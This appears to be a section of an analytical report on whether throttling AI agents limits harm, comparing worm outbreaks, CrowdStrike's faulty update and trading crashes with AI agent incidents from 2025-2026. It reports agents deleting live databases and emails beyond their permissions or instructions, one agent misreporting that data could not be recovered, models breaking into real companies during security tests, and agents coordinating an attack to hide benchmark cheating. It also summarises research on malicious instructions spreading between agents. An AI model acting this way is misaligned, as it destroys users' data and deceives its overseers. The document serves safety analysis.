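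The Slammer worm carried no destructive instructions, but it did harm by overloading networks. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) describes the resulting cancelled flights, disabled cash machines and problems at an emergency call centre. The worm's growth slowed after about three minutes because its copies were competing for the same bandwidth. Six months before the outbreak, Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw the worm exploited, and machines with the fix could not be infected, however fast the worm spread.

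### Instructions that pass between agents

A worm needs a flaw in a program's code, but an AI agent may pass on a fault just because it accepts a message as true. Nagaraj and Lee therefore model spread through both technical flaws and persuasion. Each route has a branching ratio, the average number of agents to which one affected agent passes the fault, and they show that under certain conditions the two ratios add up. If those conditions hold and each ratio is 0.6, neither route could sustain an outbreak alone, but their sum is 1.2, above the threshold of 1 at which an outbreak can sustain itself. A company that isolates its agents' networks but lets the agents email one another leaves the persuasion route open.

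Agents that defer to one another can also fail together, even if they run on different models. If they rely more on their peers when conditions are confusing, one agent's mistake can spread to all the others just when independent judgment is most useful.

Researchers have shown that malicious instructions can spread this way. In *Agent Smith* (2024), Xiangming Gu and colleagues simulated up to a million agents that chatted in pairs and could exchange images. They gave a specially altered image to one agent, and the number of compromised agents grew exponentially as the image passed between them. The same year, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built a test email assistant that could be tricked into forwarding malicious instructions to other assistants.

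Both experiments used models that are now old, and both teams designed their attacks to spread. The results show that attacks can spread between agents, but they are weak evidence of how often ordinary mistakes would pass between today's agents. Stein wrote in 2026 that harms from large numbers of interacting agents were still mostly theoretical.

### What an agent can reach

The damage from one faulty action (b) depends on what the agent can reach, which its tools only partly determine. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive files through a dedicated Drive tool, through a web browser if it has the user's login details, or by running code if it has the right access token. Removing the Drive tool would leave the other two routes open.

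Stein distinguishes narrow tools, such as one that only sends cryptocurrency, from general ones that can operate a browser or a whole computer. General tools accounted for most of the growth in tools that change things. They are harder to assess because their reach depends on which accounts and passwords are available on the machine.

Nagaraj and Lee's blast radius includes unused permissions that an attacker might activate. Banks similarly count part of an undrawn credit line as money at risk, because borrowers in trouble tend to draw on it.

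Suppose each faulty action in an agent's usual work puts $5,000 at risk, but the agent's password also opens systems worth $2 million. If only 1% of faulty actions reach those systems and destroy them, the average damage is about $25,000, five times the figure for its usual work alone. A company that estimates b from its activity logs will miss most of this risk.

Harm can occur without an attacker. An agent that meets an obstacle may try whatever credentials it can find, as in the 2026 case of PocketOS, a software company that lost its live database to an agent. An agent that can both read private files and send email can leak the files, although neither permission alone would be enough. Five private sources and two ways to send data out make ten possible leaks. Doubling both makes forty, so the number of dangerous combinations can rise faster than the number of permissions.

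Backups reduce b only if the agent can't damage them too. If a backup fails independently 1% of the time, 99 out of 100 accidental deletions are recoverable, but none are if the same command deletes both the data and the backup.

In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, Huang and Zhou (2026) recommend nested limits on an agent. Its programs run in a restricted environment, with further limits on which files and networks it can use and caps on its requests and spending. If one limit fails, the next should still contain the damage. Each layer also makes the agent less useful, so they suggest the tightest limits that still let it finish its task.

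### One update and 8.5 million machines

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon software, which runs deep inside Windows to detect attacks. Machines that loaded the update crashed, and many crashed again whenever they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included some at airlines, banks and hospitals.

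CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. In that time, the update disabled about 1,800 machines a second on average. Every machine received the fault from the same source, whereas Slammer spread from one machine to another. The fault's reach depended on how many customers had given CrowdStrike's software that level of access.

Limiting how many machines CrowdStrike's update could reach in its first hour, as in a staged release, would have helped. A daily limit on the number of updates wouldn't have, because CrowdStrike published just one.

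Withdrawing the update protected machines that hadn't yet received it but didn't repair the others. Technicians had to fix many of those by hand, one at a time, like the engineer with 100 broken agents. The stop time was a little over an hour, but the disruption lasted for days.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Repair was at least possible after the CrowdStrike failure. If an agent sends money that nobody can recover, or publishes confidential records, stopping the agent afterwards doesn't undo the harm. Nagaraj and Lee's proof that monitoring can't replace prevention is about actions like these.

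The proof assumes that these actions take effect instantly, that they occur at some average rate, the *hazard* (λ), and that nothing the operator does while the agent is running can change that rate. The chance of at least one catastrophe in t hours is then

1 − e^(−λ × t)

An agent with a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each hour has a 58% chance of causing one if it runs all year, regardless of how many monitors it has. The operator can reduce that chance only by lowering the hourly risk beforehand, for example by removing a customer service agent's ability to make payments.

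Nagaraj and Lee also show why a small chance of catastrophe can make a safety target unreachable. Suppose catastrophes cost at least $50,000 each and happen in about 0.6% of sessions. The average loss in the worst 1% of sessions is then at least about $30,000. If the company's limit is $2,500, it can't meet the limit even by detecting and reversing every other mistake.

The harm that a limit on failures allows also depends on the number of sessions. If a company runs a million sessions a year, a limit of one irreversible catastrophe per thousand sessions would allow a thousand catastrophes a year.

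### Whether slowing an agent prevents irreversible harm

The argument's weak point is its assumption that the hazard is fixed. Nagaraj and Lee include throttling among the interventions that leave the hazard unchanged, which would mean that an agent slowed to a tenth of its speed is just as likely to cause a catastrophe in the next hour as it would be at full speed. This is implausible if catastrophes come from the agent's own actions, because a slower agent takes fewer actions.

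If each action has a one-in-a-million chance of being catastrophic, slowing the agent from ten actions a second to one cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 3.5% to 0.36% per hour. But the chance per task stays the same (0.06% for a task of 600 actions), as it does with the command that deletes a whole database. Nagaraj and Lee's conclusion is therefore wrong per hour but right per task, at least when the catastrophe comes without warning.

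Some catastrophes do come with a warning. An agent that has misunderstood its instructions may make several odd but harmless changes before it deletes something important. Suppose that once a fault begins, each action has a 1% chance of being irreversible, and a supervisor needs ten seconds to stop the agent. The chance of irreversible harm is about 10% at one action a second and 63% at ten. Slowing the agent makes each task safer here because the supervisor is more likely to stop it before it does something irreversible.

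Monitoring can also limit the damage when each irreversible action is small. Nagaraj and Lee's formula gives the chance of at least one catastrophe, but not how many occur. If an agent is emailing confidential records to strangers one at a time, nobody can take back the first email, but stopping the agent after ten is much better than after ten thousand.

Operators can often delay an action that would otherwise be instant. For example, a bank can hold a payment for an hour before sending it. Nagaraj and Lee accept that monitoring works in these cases, but they classify the delay as prevention because it changes what the agent can do. Their claim that only prevention works is therefore narrower than it sounds. The delay and the monitoring depend on each other, since the hold gives someone time to check the payment and is no use unless they do.

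## Losses and brakes in automated trading

Stock exchanges have long used delays, pauses and automatic limits. Trading programs have acted faster than people can respond for about two decades, and their mistakes can be measured in dollars, so markets are a close and well-documented precedent for fast AI agents. The dollar losses can overstate the total harm, because when a trading firm pays too much for a share, the seller gains what the firm loses, whereas nobody gains when an agent deletes a database.

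### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, it lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later took action against the firm, and the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault back nine years:

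- In 2003, Knight stopped using a trading function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
- In 2005, Knight moved the part of the code that counted purchased shares and told Power Peg when an order was complete. Nobody tested Power Peg again.
- In late July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, and no second person checked the installation.
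- From 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
- When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because nothing told it that it had finished.

While handling 212 customer orders, the router made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second and nearly 19,000 for each customer order. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares that it would have to buy back.

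Senior staff saw large positions building up at the open but couldn't quickly find the cause, and they left the router connected to the market while they looked. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those as well. In the basic harm formula, an agent's action rate stays constant until someone stops it, but people who don't yet understand a fault can easily increase the rate.

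### What an earlier stop would have saved

Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. If the losses grew at a constant rate, stopping the router after five minutes would have saved about $409 million.

The real saving may have been larger, because big orders move prices. Researchers usually find that an order moves the price roughly in proportion to the square root of its size. The total extra cost then grows with order size to the power 1.5, so a trader who buys four times as many shares pays twice as much extra per share and eight times as much extra in total.

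| Router stopped after | Loss if proportional to time | Loss if it grows with the power 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $10 million | $1.5 million |
| 5 minutes | $51 million | $17 million |
| 20 minutes | $204 million | $136 million |
| 45 minutes | $460 million | $460 million |

Both columns are calculated as if orders flowed at a steady rate. Knight's failed repair increased that rate partway through, so its losses in the early minutes were probably even smaller than these figures.

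Because cost grows with position size to the power of 1.5, harm per faulty action (b) rises with speed. If a faulty router works twice as fast and people take just as long to stop it, it builds up twice the position at 2.8 times the cost. This raises the basic model's exponent for harm per task from 1 to 1.5, and for harm per hour from 2 to 2.5.

Knight's unwanted positions collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic limit would have stopped the router within about a second, without anyone having to react quickly. Knight eventually lost about 7% of the value of its positions. The same percentage loss on $2 million would have been $140,000.

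### Limits and kill switches

US brokers were already supposed to have such controls. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires automatic checks that block orders that would exceed a firm's capital limits or appear to be mistakes or duplicates. Knight paid $12 million in the first case the SEC brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

Knight had a *kill switch* that automatically shut down some strategies in one of its trading groups when their losses passed a limit. But the router had no equivalent, and the tool that staff used to watch the firm's positions sent no alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk used test data by mistake. It fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

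The evidence for pre-trade limits comes mostly from failures like Knight's, because an order that a limit blocks leaves no loss to measure. Knight's failure is still a strong case for them. Slowing the router to a tenth of its speed would still have left a loss of $15 million to $46 million over the same 45 minutes, and would have made the router much less useful on every other day. A position limit has little effect until something goes wrong, provided the firm sets it high enough to allow ordinary business.

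### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

Knight's loss began with a clear malfunction, but the programs involved in the *flash crash* two years earlier seem mostly to have worked as intended. The Dow Jones index fell about 900 points in under five minutes and regained most of them in the next fifteen.

According to the official account quoted in *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The company's program aimed to sell contracts at 9% of the previous minute's total trading volume, regardless of price.

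Much of the selling initially went to *high-frequency traders*, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. They soon began passing the contracts among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to official findings reported in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The fund's program counted those trades as market volume, so its 9% rule called for selling about 2,400 more contracts, although hardly any new buyers had arrived.

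By 2:45:28, buyers were offering to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the morning's level. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. During the pause, traders could still place and cancel orders, and trading restarted with an auction. Prices stabilised at once, then began to rise, and were almost back to their earlier level by 3:08.

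The timing suggests that the pause helped, but this was a single event, and prices might have fallen far enough to attract buyers without it. A person can react to an alarm in five seconds but can hardly understand a market crash in that time, so any benefit probably came from programs placing new orders.

The fund's role is also disputed. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the program didn't push the price down because it waited for buyers to accept its offers. A later study by Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the program's orders were market orders, which sell immediately at the best price available.

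Still, the fund's sales allow an unusually direct comparison between slow and fast selling. It had made a sale of similar size within the previous year, and the first 75,000 contracts took five hours, according to The Trade's *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun*. On May 6, it sold about 35,000 in under 14 minutes, at least ten times as fast. Speed wasn't the only difference, since the earlier sale also took account of price and was partly done by hand, and markets were already nervous on May 6.

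Kirilenko and colleagues suggest why speed would matter. The high-frequency traders and other short-term middlemen never held more than 6,000 contracts combined. If nobody else had bought, the slow sale would have filled that capacity in 24 minutes and the fast one in less than two and a half, so longer-term buyers had much less time to arrive during the fast sale. The same applies to any limited capacity that recovers over time, such as a team that can repair only so many records an hour.

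The paper also found that the high-frequency traders didn't change how they traded during the crash. A monitor looking for one misbehaving program might therefore have found nothing, because the damage came from how the programs affected one another.

### Price moves too fast for people

Much smaller crashes happen often. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, argued that these crashes are a sign of markets in which people can no longer intervene. An earlier version, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), counted 18,520 cases between 2006 and 2011, or about a dozen every trading day, in which a share price moved at least ten times in the same direction, by more than 0.8% in total, within 1.5 seconds.

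The sizes of the longer events followed a power law, as is common in financial markets, but the pattern broke down when Johnson and colleagues included events shorter than about a second. They took this as evidence of a change from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone, and compared the timescale to the 650 milliseconds a chess grandmaster needs to realise that her king is in checkmate.

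Their explanation is crowding. In their model, very fast programs have to be simple, so there are fewer distinct strategies than traders, and many traders make the same move. Price swings grow roughly with the square root of the number of traders when strategies are varied, but in direct proportion to that number when they are crowded. With crowding, four times as many traders would therefore make swings four times as large instead of twice as large. The simulated market of language models described earlier, where pricing errors multiplied after every model read the same false commentary, is consistent with this explanation. However, neither their model nor that simulation measures what AI agents do with real money.

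Other researchers doubt that machines reacting to one another cause most of these events:

- Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, examined 5,140 of them in four volatile months. About 68% began with *intermarket sweep orders*, which can run through the orders on one exchange even if better prices are available elsewhere. Golub and colleagues blame market regulation and the splitting of trade among many exchanges.
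- Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, found that a single large order moved the price by at least 0.5% in about 60% of events. A person could have placed that order. However, their data recorded times only to the nearest second.
- Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, used much finer timings from 2014 and 2021 and found a similar pattern. The gap between buying and selling prices tended to widen before the event, which suggests that the main cause was a temporary shortage of orders to trade against.

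The objections seem right about the cause. An event that lasts 400 milliseconds doesn't have to result from fast decisions, just as an agent can delete a database instantly after thinking about it for an hour. But the objections don't affect the other half of the argument, that nobody can intervene during such an event. Prices also don't always recover. Braun and colleagues found that in about 30% of events, prices had regained less than a fifth of the change even after dozens of further trades.

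### Whether halts calm markets

After the flash crash, US regulators introduced five-minute pauses for individual stocks. Under the current rules, trading in a stock pauses if its price reaches the edge of its permitted band and doesn't move back within 15 seconds (Moise, 2023). The whole market stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%, except late in the afternoon. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*.

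Trading halts happen when prices are already unstable, so it is hard to measure whether they work. Paused stocks will usually look worse afterwards than other stocks, even if the pause helped. The same problem arises when comparing AI agents that a monitor has interrupted with agents that it has left alone.

Hautsch and Horvath (2017), in *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, compared 195 pauses on the Nasdaq exchange with 1,755 similar price moves from the period before pauses existed. For about half an hour after a pause, prices were about twice as volatile as they would have been without one. The cost of trading also rose. But the pauses tended to interrupt runaway price trends and helped traders find a new price.

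The more recent *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses* (Kasahara and Yamada, 2026) found instead that pauses on the Tokyo Stock Exchange reduced volatility over the next 30 minutes by about 31%. They also narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices. The exchange sets its thresholds in yen instead of percentages, so a stock may pause after a move of 1.5% or only after 3%, depending on its price. The study used this variation to compare stocks that were more or less likely to pause for reasons unrelated to how troubled they were. A simple comparison of paused and unpaused stocks would have suggested that pauses increased volatility.

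Kasahara and Yamada's method is probably more reliable, because it compares stocks under the same rules rather than with an earlier period. But they mainly studied pauses at the morning opening, whereas the Nasdaq pauses interrupted trading already under way. Tokyo's pauses can also end as soon as enough opposing orders arrive, and their median length was three minutes. Given these differences, both studies could be right about their own exchange.

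In the Tokyo data, traders used the pause to place new orders against the initial price move, which reversed about 14% of it before trading began. The pause helped less for volatile stocks that had recently fallen, especially when the whole market was falling, which is when regulators would most want it to work.

Badly set thresholds can halt trading more often than necessary. In *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan*, Hughes found that US single-stock pauses fell by more than 75% after regulators improved the starting price used to measure each stock's moves.

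### Rushing to trade before a halt

A trader who expects a halt may hurry to sell before it begins, pushing the price towards the threshold. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. Hautsch and Horvath found higher volatility in the half hour before Nasdaq pauses than before similar price moves in the earlier period. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) finds, in both a model and market data, that volatility and trading rise sharply as a market-wide halt approaches.

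China's new market-wide circuit breakers halted trading on January 4 and 7, 2016, and regulators then suspended them. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concluded that the circuit breakers had delayed price adjustment and added to volatility. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found that, among a small group of Chinese stocks, the pull towards a price ceiling grew as much as sixfold as the market neared its halt threshold.

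Two studies of other markets found no such rush before trading halts. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) examined 3,271 short interruptions on two European exchanges. The other study, by the World Federation of Exchanges and described by DerivSource, found that US traders held back before market-wide halts and that conditions generally improved afterwards. The federation represents the exchanges that run these halts, which may bias its study, but Clapham also found no rush. The rush may be stronger when a halt is long or could close the market for the day, since traders then have more to lose by waiting.

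Most AI agents have little reason to rush, because they aren't competing to get out of anything. The exceptions are agents that compete for something scarce, such as tickets, or share a quota that is about to run out.

### Delays of microseconds and batch auctions

Some exchanges slow trading all the time instead of only in emergencies. IEX, a US stock exchange, sends incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled optical fibre, which delays them by 350 microseconds. The delay gives the exchange time to update certain orders before faster traders can exploit their old prices.

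Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) proposed *frequent batch auctions*. An exchange would collect orders for a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price. A trader would usually gain nothing by arriving a few microseconds before a rival. The idea is practical at slower speeds. Taiwan's stock exchange ran an auction every five seconds until it switched to continuous trading in 2020.

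Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) used London Stock Exchange records to estimate how much removing the reward for speed could save investors. Traders raced to exploit an outdated price about once a minute in each large stock, and the typical race lasted 5 to 10 microseconds. The paper estimates that eliminating these races would reduce investors' cost of trading by about 17%. Batch auctions are one way to remove the reward for speed, but the paper's estimate doesn't show whether they would prevent crashes.

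Neither measure would have helped Knight much. A 350-microsecond delay postpones every bad order equally, so just as many get through. With ten auctions a second, each could still have included about 150 of Knight's trades. Similarly, a one-second delay on every payment limits an AI agent to one payment a second only if the agent waits for each payment to finish before starting the next. If it can send a hundred at once, the delay, like the bank's hold on payments described earlier, helps only if something checks the payments before the delay ends.

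### One exchange, many exchanges and no exchange

The E-mini trades on a single exchange, so one automatic pause stopped all trading in it. Individual stocks traded on many exchanges with no common pause, and some kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 stocks and funds went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Regulators later introduced single-stock pauses that apply to all US exchanges at once.

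Most AI agents are harder to pause than trading in those stocks. An agent may send email through one company, change files at another and make payments through a third, and none of the three can see or pause what the agent does at the other two. If the payment company paused the agent's transactions, the agent could still delete files.

Exchanges can also cancel some trades. They cancelled many of the most extreme trades from the flash crash but let most of Knight's stand. An agent's operator usually has no authority to reverse changes in other companies' records.

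A short pause is also less likely to limit the harm from an agent working alone. Trading pauses give other traders time to place orders that correct the price. If an agent is deleting the wrong records, there are no opposing orders to offset the error, and after a five-second pause it will continue unless a person or another program has found the mistake.

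## What the agent incidents of 2025 and 2026 show

Regulators could reconstruct Knight Capital's 45 minutes of faulty trading because exchanges keep a timed record of every order. Accounts of accidents with AI agents are much less complete. Most come from the person who lost data, often in a few social media posts, or from a company describing its own failure. They usually describe the damage, sometimes give the duration, and seldom give the action rate. Even without the rate, they are often enough to judge whether a slower agent would have done less harm.

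### Databases deleted in seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On April 24, 2026, a Cursor agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted PocketOS's live database and its backups with a single call to Railway, the company's cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

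The agent was working in a test version of the software when it hit a problem with its login details. It tried to fix the problem by deleting some storage, using an access key it had found in an unrelated file. The storage belonged to the live database. Railway's system didn't ask for confirmation, and it stored the backups with the data, so the same call erased both.

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, began rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The company apparently still had one backup, three months old, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation. Railway, which keeps separate disaster backups, later restored the data. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. That is 12,000 times as long as the nine-second deletion, so customers' losses depended far more on the speed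 of the repair than on the speed of the deletion.

Even a limit of one action an hour would have let this call through. Before making it, the agent searched unrelated files for an access key, which was a warning sign. A slower agent would have given a supervisor more time to notice that search, but only if someone was monitoring its actions as it worked.

Replit's coding agent had done something similar nine months earlier. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying it out in July 2025 when it deleted a live database during a freeze on all changes. Fortune reported that the database covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent wrote afterwards that it had destroyed months of work "in seconds", but its account isn't reliable. It told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version wouldn't work, and he then recovered the data manually.

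That false statement could have done more harm than the agent's speed did, because a user who believed it would have given up on data that was still there. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, among other changes. That separation limits what the agent can reach but does not slow it down.

A single message can also have wide effects, regardless of how quickly an agent posts it. At Meta, an internal agent publicly gave wrong advice in answer to a question on a company forum. As a result, employees had unauthorised access to company and user data for almost two hours, as Bonifield reported. Meta says nobody mishandled user data.

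### 48,218 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, or about 470 a second. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* relied only on that post, which has since disappeared, so the details may be unreliable.

An AI coding agent was repairing software for analysing old stock-options data and had to rebuild a test environment that contained links to live files elsewhere on the computer. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent treated the links as ordinary folders, followed them and deleted the live files. It also damaged the project's Git database, which holds earlier versions of every file, and the developer couldn't recover the history. Reddit users criticised the developer for not keeping a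 backup on another machine.

This agent was fast only if each deletion counts as an action. It probably ran one command or script that made the computer delete 48,218 files, so limiting how fast it could issue commands would have made no difference. A limit of 47 deletions a second would have lengthened the job to 17 minutes, and a developer who noticed after one minute would have lost about 2,800 files instead of 28,000.

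The Git history might have been lost anyway. Losing a small part of a Git database can make much of the rest unusable, so the most valuable data may have been at risk in the first few seconds.

### An inbox and a phone

The strongest argument for slower agents comes from an incident in which the user knew almost at once what was wrong. In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, gave OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent, access to her inbox and told it to confirm before acting. It deleted hundreds of emails without confirming, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). Yue messaged it from her phone, but it continued until she ran to the computer and killed every process on it, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

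After Yue saw the problem, she spent much of the time it took to stop the agent getting to the computer. An agent working at half the speed would have deleted about half as many emails in that time, as the basic formula predicts. A stop command that worked from the phone would probably have saved even more emails.

A throttle would have had to count emails instead of commands, though. Willison (2026) describes a screenshot in which the agent ran bulk commands, including one to trash everything older than February 15 that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. A single command like that can empty most of an inbox. (The word "trash" suggests that Yue could have retrieved some of the emails, but it isn't clear whether she did.)

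Yue had already tried the agent on a small test inbox, where it worked well enough that she trusted it. According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, she thinks the size of the real inbox triggered *compaction*, in which an agent condenses its record of the conversation to save space. Compaction can drop earlier instructions. If Yue is right, the chance of a fault rose with the size of the job, and a trial on a small inbox couldn't have revealed the problem.

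### Break-ins that took hours

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during security tests. In these tests, a model has to break into a practice computer and find hidden text. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The four incidents involved seven runs, because four runs of one test attacked the same real company, whose name closely matched the fictional target's.

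These agents acted slowly. According to Anthropic, each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, and the three runs it examined most closely contained 1,881, 1,329 and 2,074 actions. The average pace was therefore between one action every 17 seconds and one every minute and a half. A person could have kept up with that, although some single actions had a wide reach. One run scanned about 9,000 possible targets.

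Anthropic took months to discover some of these incidents. It found the first three on July 24, a day after it started looking, though the earliest of them dated from April. In August it found the fourth, from January. The two affected organisations it had reached by late July hadn't noticed anything, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

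In one run, a slower agent would probably have done no harm, because the test had a time limit. Slowing the agents might not have helped in the other runs, because the stop time was weeks or months, and even the longest run would have finished in about two weeks at a tenth of its speed.

In that run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems ran the package in the hour or so before PyPI's automatic checks removed it, and the model used what it learned from one of them to enter a security company's database. It first published the package around action 1,400, and the session timed out at action 1,881. At two thirds of that speed, it would have reached about action 1,250 by the timeout and would not have published the package. This assumes that it worked at a steady pace and Anthropic wouldn't have given a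 slower model more time.

The January run ended when the model ran out of tokens. A slower model would have used the same number of tokens on the same actions, but over a longer time. The January model had also tried to give up eight times, but its way to stop, like Yue's, didn't work, in this case because of a fault in the test software.

The run with 2,074 actions shows how much a supervisor's chance of stopping an agent depends on the agent's speed. Claude Opus 4.7 found the real company around action 1,816 and began downloading its users' email addresses about 25 actions later. At its average pace, those 25 actions took between 7 and 25 minutes, long enough for someone reading the log to step in. At ten actions a second, they would have taken about two and a half seconds.

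In the remaining incident, an internal research model stopped on its own when it recognised the name of a real company. Anthropic replayed that moment many times, and the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. If the chance were the same for every further ten actions, the model would take about 180 actions on average to stop. Anthropic isn't sure that the chances are independent. If they aren't, the model might have gone on indefinitely. Either way, when the model stops depends on how many actions it has taken, so its speed wouldn't change the damage it does first.

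Warnings seem to lose their effect as an agent takes more actions. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with a reminder to stay within the task, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came right before its next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. A supervisor who repeats a warning every minute would therefore have much less influence over an agent that takes ten actions a second than over one that takes a single action a minute.

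In all seven runs, Anthropic had asked the models to attack something and had removed the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. Anthropic considers the same behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The four incidents do not include one that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August, in which the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

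### One testing company and several developers

Meta confirmed in August 2026 that one of its Muse Spark models had broken into another company's systems during a security test. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", the outside company that ran the test, according to Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, also during a test by Irregular, and the model reportedly took no information (Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, 2026).

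Irregular also built the tests in Anthropic's four incidents, and it was involved in a similar case at OpenAI, according to a news report that Willison quotes. The common weakness was in the test environment, so using several developers' models gave no protection. For the same reason, these incidents aren't independent evidence that models from different developers are equally prone to break-ins.

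Meta promised a full retrospective, according to Fortune (2026). Without knowing how many actions the agents took and how long those actions took, outsiders can't tell whether a slower Muse Spark or Gemini would have done less harm.

### Hundreds of agents at once

The OpenAI case is the best example so far of harm from many copies of an agent. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a difficult security test and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files with one another, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

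iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* reports that the July attack lasted days and that OpenAI now traces its origin to May, seven weeks earlier. Slowing the agents to half speed might have delayed the attack by some weeks, but seven weeks of warning signs had already gone unread because OpenAI didn't know about the messages before the breach.

At one message a minute, a single reviewer would need 29 working weeks of 40 hours to read 70,000 messages. The outside investigators, from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, spent six days on their reconstruction and relied heavily on AI to analyse the transcripts.

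A smaller fleet might not have produced the attack. In a shared message channel like the one described earlier, any agent can contact any other, so the number of possible contacts grows with the square of the number of agents. But the attack happened in one run with one fleet, which can't show how many agents would have joined in if OpenAI had started half as many.

### Sweeping actions and long runs

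The table puts the incidents side by side.

| Incident | Harmful actions | Duration | Time until someone noticed | Access | Recovery | Would a slower agent have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Probably a few commands | Seconds, by the agent's account | Not reported | Live database | Full, by hand | Probably not |
| Yue's inbox, February 2026 | Hundreds of deletions, partly in bulk | Not reported | Apparently soon after it began | Whole inbox | Not reported | Yes |
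| PocketOS, April 2026 | 1 | 9 seconds | Not reported | Live database and backups | Restored by Railway; 30-hour outage | Only if someone was watching the earlier steps |
| Anthropic's tests, January to July 2026 | Some of the 1,329 to 2,074 actions in each run examined closely | 10 to 34 hours a run | Up to about seven months | Open internet | Package removed in an hour; copied data can't be recalled | In one run, because of its time limit |
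| Google's test, May 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Three companies' systems | Reportedly nothing taken | Unclear |
| OpenAI's test, May to July 2026 | About 700 agents took part | Days | At least seven weeks | Hugging Face's systems | Not reported | Probably not |
| Meta's test, confirmed August 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Another company's systems | Accounts of the damage conflict | Unclear |
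| Developer's files, September 2026 | 48,218 deletions, probably from one command | 103 seconds | Not reported | Live project files | File history lost | Only with a limit on deletions and someone watching |

In the PocketOS and Replit cases, the agent did nearly all the damage with one or a few sweeping actions. Speed hardly matters in such cases, because the agent reaches everything at risk almost immediately. The harm depended instead on the agent having permission to delete a live database and on somebody else holding a copy.

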